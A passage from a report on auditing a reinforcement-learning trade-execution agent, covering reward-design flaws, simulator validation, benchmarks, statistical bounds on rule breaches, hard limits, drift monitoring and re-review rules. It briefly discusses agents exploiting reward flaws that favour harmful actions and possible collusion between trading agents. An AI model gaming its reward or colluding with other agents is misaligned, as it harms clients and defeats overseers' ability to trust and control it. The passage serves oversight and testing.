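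One check is to calculate the reward for a purchase and for a sale. A price above VWAP is good for a seller and bad for a buyer, so the code must reverse the sign for one of them.

The auditor can also check what the cut-off does to large losses. Suppose an action improves the result by 0.5 standard deviations 80% of the time and worsens it by 5 the other 20%. Its true average is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.6. With the cut-off, the loss counts as only 1 and the average becomes 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2, so training would favour this action over one that changes nothing. The cut-off is useful because it stops a few extreme results from dominating training, but the auditor should check how the agent behaves when a large loss is possible.

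The auditor should also add up the rewards for a whole order. Suppose a seller's gaps in three equal intervals are +1, −4 and +1, an average of −0.67. If each gap covers only its own interval, the changes in the gap, starting from zero, are +1, −5 and +5. These rewards add up to +1, so the agent gets a positive total for a bad order. If each gap covers the order so far, the rewards add up to the true result. The patent claims could be read either way, so the auditor needs the code to see which method the system uses.

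### Checking the simulator

The auditor can test the simulator simply by running the broker's old execution algorithm in it on last year's orders and comparing the simulated costs with the real ones. The comparison should separate small orders from large ones, because a replay of historical data may be accurate for orders too small to move the price but badly wrong for larger ones.

Hafsi and Vittori (2024), in *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided some of the limits of historical data by training their agent in ABIDES, a simulator with many artificial traders that can react to the agent's orders. But the auditor then has to check whether these traders react as real ones do.

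A simulator's model of price impact, meaning how far trades move the price, may explain very little of the price movement. In *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026), the impact model passed its test on new data by explaining more than 2% of the variation. Such a low figure can be acceptable because most price movements have nothing to do with any one order. But the agent learns how much it costs to trade fast from this small, uncertain share of the variation, so the auditor should retrain the agent with higher and lower impact to see whether its policy changes.

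RBC Borealis recommends having several agents learn together in the simulator to speed up training. If the agents learned this way, the auditor should also run a forced-deviation test for collusion.

### Comparing the agent with a simple benchmark

The market VWAP in the formula that Burhani and colleagues use includes the agent's own trades, which can hide some of the agent's costs. Suppose the agent buys 40% of the day's volume at 100.10, and everyone else trades at 100.00. The VWAP is 100.04, so the agent's slippage is 0.06, although it paid 0.10 more than the others.

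The agent's buying may also raise the price for everyone. If the order arrived when the price was 100.00 and all trading then took place around 100.50 because of the agent, its slippage would be close to zero against VWAP but about 0.50 against the arrival price. The auditor should therefore use both benchmarks.

The audit should also compare the agent with a simple algorithm that follows the usual volume pattern, such as VWAP. In *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation*, a PPO agent had an average slippage of 2.13 basis points against the arrival price, compared with 5.23 for a VWAP algorithm. The test used 4,900 orders that weren't in the training data, worth $21 billion in total, so the difference was about $6.5 million. The orders ran in a simulator, so this saving is only as reliable as the simulator's model of market impact.

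The broker can check such a saving by randomly assigning live orders to two groups, as a bank could when validating its agent. If the cost of an order again has a standard deviation of 20 basis points, the broker needs about 700 orders in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 basis points, and about 6,300 for a difference of 1 basis point. With half as many orders, it would miss either difference about half the time. The broker should fix the number of orders and the benchmark before the test starts, so that it can't stop when the agent happens to be ahead.

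### What 3,000 clean tests prove

The auditor also wants to know how often the agent would break a rule, for example by trying to buy more shares than the client ordered. Suppose 3,000 independent tests find no breach. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the tests leave plausible:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

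If more than 0.1% of tests led to a breach, the chance of 3,000 clean tests in a row would be below 5%. This makes 0.1% the 95% upper confidence bound on the breach rate.

At a rate of 0.1%, an agent making 4.88 million decisions a day would breach the rule about 4,880 times a day. This is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. To lower the bound to one breach a day, the auditor would need about 14.6 million clean tests. If one of the 3,000 tests had found a breach, the bound would have been about 0.16%, or 7,700 breaches a day.

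### Why market tests are rarely independent

The calculation assumes that each test is a new, independent draw from the conditions in which the agent will trade. Market data rarely satisfy this assumption. Consecutive states of an order book are nearly the same, and thousands of stocks can react to the same interest-rate news.

The 3,000 tests might come from only 60 trading days, with 50 tests from each. If breaches occur only when something affects the whole day, such as a faulty data feed, then 50 tests on a normal day provide no more information than one. The auditor would effectively have 60 tests, so the upper bound would be about 5% of days, or 12 to 13 trading days a year. Taking one test from each of 3,000 days would be better, but that would require about 12 years of data, and the markets in the earliest years may not resemble today's.

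The tests also lose their value if developers keep adjusting the agent until it passes them. By then the agent has been tuned to those 3,000 cases, and the auditor needs new ones.

### Testing rare conditions

A random sample contains few rare events. If one decision in 500 takes place during a market crisis, 3,000 tests will include about six such decisions. Even if the agent passes all six and the tests are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on its breach rate in a crisis is 39%.

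The auditor therefore has to create such conditions. The tests might include a trading halt, a frozen price feed, a spread ten times its usual size, an order book with no buyers, and a large order with seconds left. For each test, the auditor should write down the acceptable actions before running the agent, because almost any action can seem reasonable afterwards. Thousands of simulated crashes can lower the upper bound for crashes like those in the simulator, but the next real crash may differ from them, a problem known as distribution shift.

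Basar quotes an RBC executive saying that Aiden kept performing strongly while the bank was testing it in March 2020, when the pandemic caused extreme volatility. This is better evidence than a simulated crash, but it includes no figures and covers only one crisis.

### Covering the rest with hard limits

Because testing leaves so much uncertainty, the broker also needs hard limits on every order. If the maximum order size is 1,000 shares, the auditor can read the short program that enforces this limit and confirm that it allows an order for 1,000 shares and blocks one for 1,001. The limit applies to all 4.88 million decisions, including those made in conditions nobody has tested.

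A penalty in the reward makes a breach less likely, but only blocking the action can prevent it. Taylor's slides point out that RL maximises expected reward and doesn't enforce "what not to do", and suggest filtering the agent's actions. Burhani and colleagues describe both approaches. A scheduler keeps the agent close to the usual volume pattern, and the reward includes a penalty for leaving the schedule.

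Limits can also cap the total damage without any statistics. Suppose a client wants to sell $10 million of shares, and the program blocks any sale more than 1% below the arrival price. However bad the agent's decisions are, the shares it sells will bring in at most $100,000 less than they would have at the arrival price. If the share price falls, the client may still be left with unsold shares.

### Monitoring the live agent

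Hernandez-Leal and colleagues suggest detecting unusual behaviour with a system that keeps a rolling average of the agent's action probabilities, weighted towards recent decisions, and compares each new decision with it. If the difference is large enough, the system marks the period for someone to examine.

This catches sudden changes but can miss slow ones, because the average shifts as the agent's behavior changes. If the share of immediate trades rose from 15% to 30% over three months, individual decisions might not stand out. The broker should also compare the agent with a fixed record of how it behaved when it passed its last review, and keep comparing live costs with the simulator's forecasts.

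### When to review it again

The 3,000 clean tests apply to one set of weights, so a retrained version starts with none. Since a full review every month would be impractical, the broker could agree in advance what each kind of change requires:

| What happened | What the broker does |
|---|---|
| Routine retraining | Repeats the fixed tests with some new cases, and compares the old and new versions on the same recorded states |
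| The two versions differ by more than the agreed amount | Holds back the new version until someone has examined the differences |
| New inputs, reward, actions or simulator | Carries out a full review |
| New market, type of asset or benchmark | Carries out a full review |
| A looser limit | Recalculates the worst possible loss and repeats the stress tests |
| Failed replay, breach or unexplained rise in costs | Switches to the simple algorithm and investigates |

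Under these rules, Aiden would have needed a full review when it expanded from VWAP to arrival price and another when it expanded from North America to Europe. A move into currencies would also need one.

The table assumes that retraining happens at a known time. RBC Capital Markets advertised Aiden Arrival as gaining experience in real time, which could mean that its weights change while it trades, or only that it collects data for later training. Burhani and colleagues describe a master model that learns from individual agents and passes changes to the others. If that happened during live trading, something one agent learned from a faulty price feed could spread to all of them before anyone tested it. The hypothetical broker can avoid this by freezing the weights between reviews, as Nasdaq does between retrainings.

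### What the auditor can answer

Even with full access, the auditor can't answer every question with the same confidence:

| Kind of answer | Question | Evidence or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| From records | Which version made this decision? | Stored fingerprint of the weights |
| From records | Do the logged inputs, memory and random draw lead to the same order? | Replay |
| From records | Did a limit or a member of staff change the order? | Order messages and control logs |
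| From records | Who approved this version, and which tests had it passed? | Approval and test records |
| Only statistically | Does the agent cost less than a simple algorithm? | Random assignment of live orders |
| Only statistically | How often would it break a rule in familiar conditions? | Independent tests and an upper bound |
| Only statistically | Does the simulator predict real costs? | Comparison with past live orders |
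| Only statistically | Does the new version behave like the old one? | Both versions run on a sample of recorded states |
| No reliable answer | What will it do in a crisis unlike any in the tests? | No sample represents those conditions |
| No reliable answer | What would this order have cost if the agent had waited? | The market took only one path |
| No reliable answer | What short, accurate reason explains this choice? | Rerunning with changed inputs shows influence, but the policy may have no short description |
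| No reliable answer | Will it collude with other firms' agents? | The auditor doesn't have those agents |
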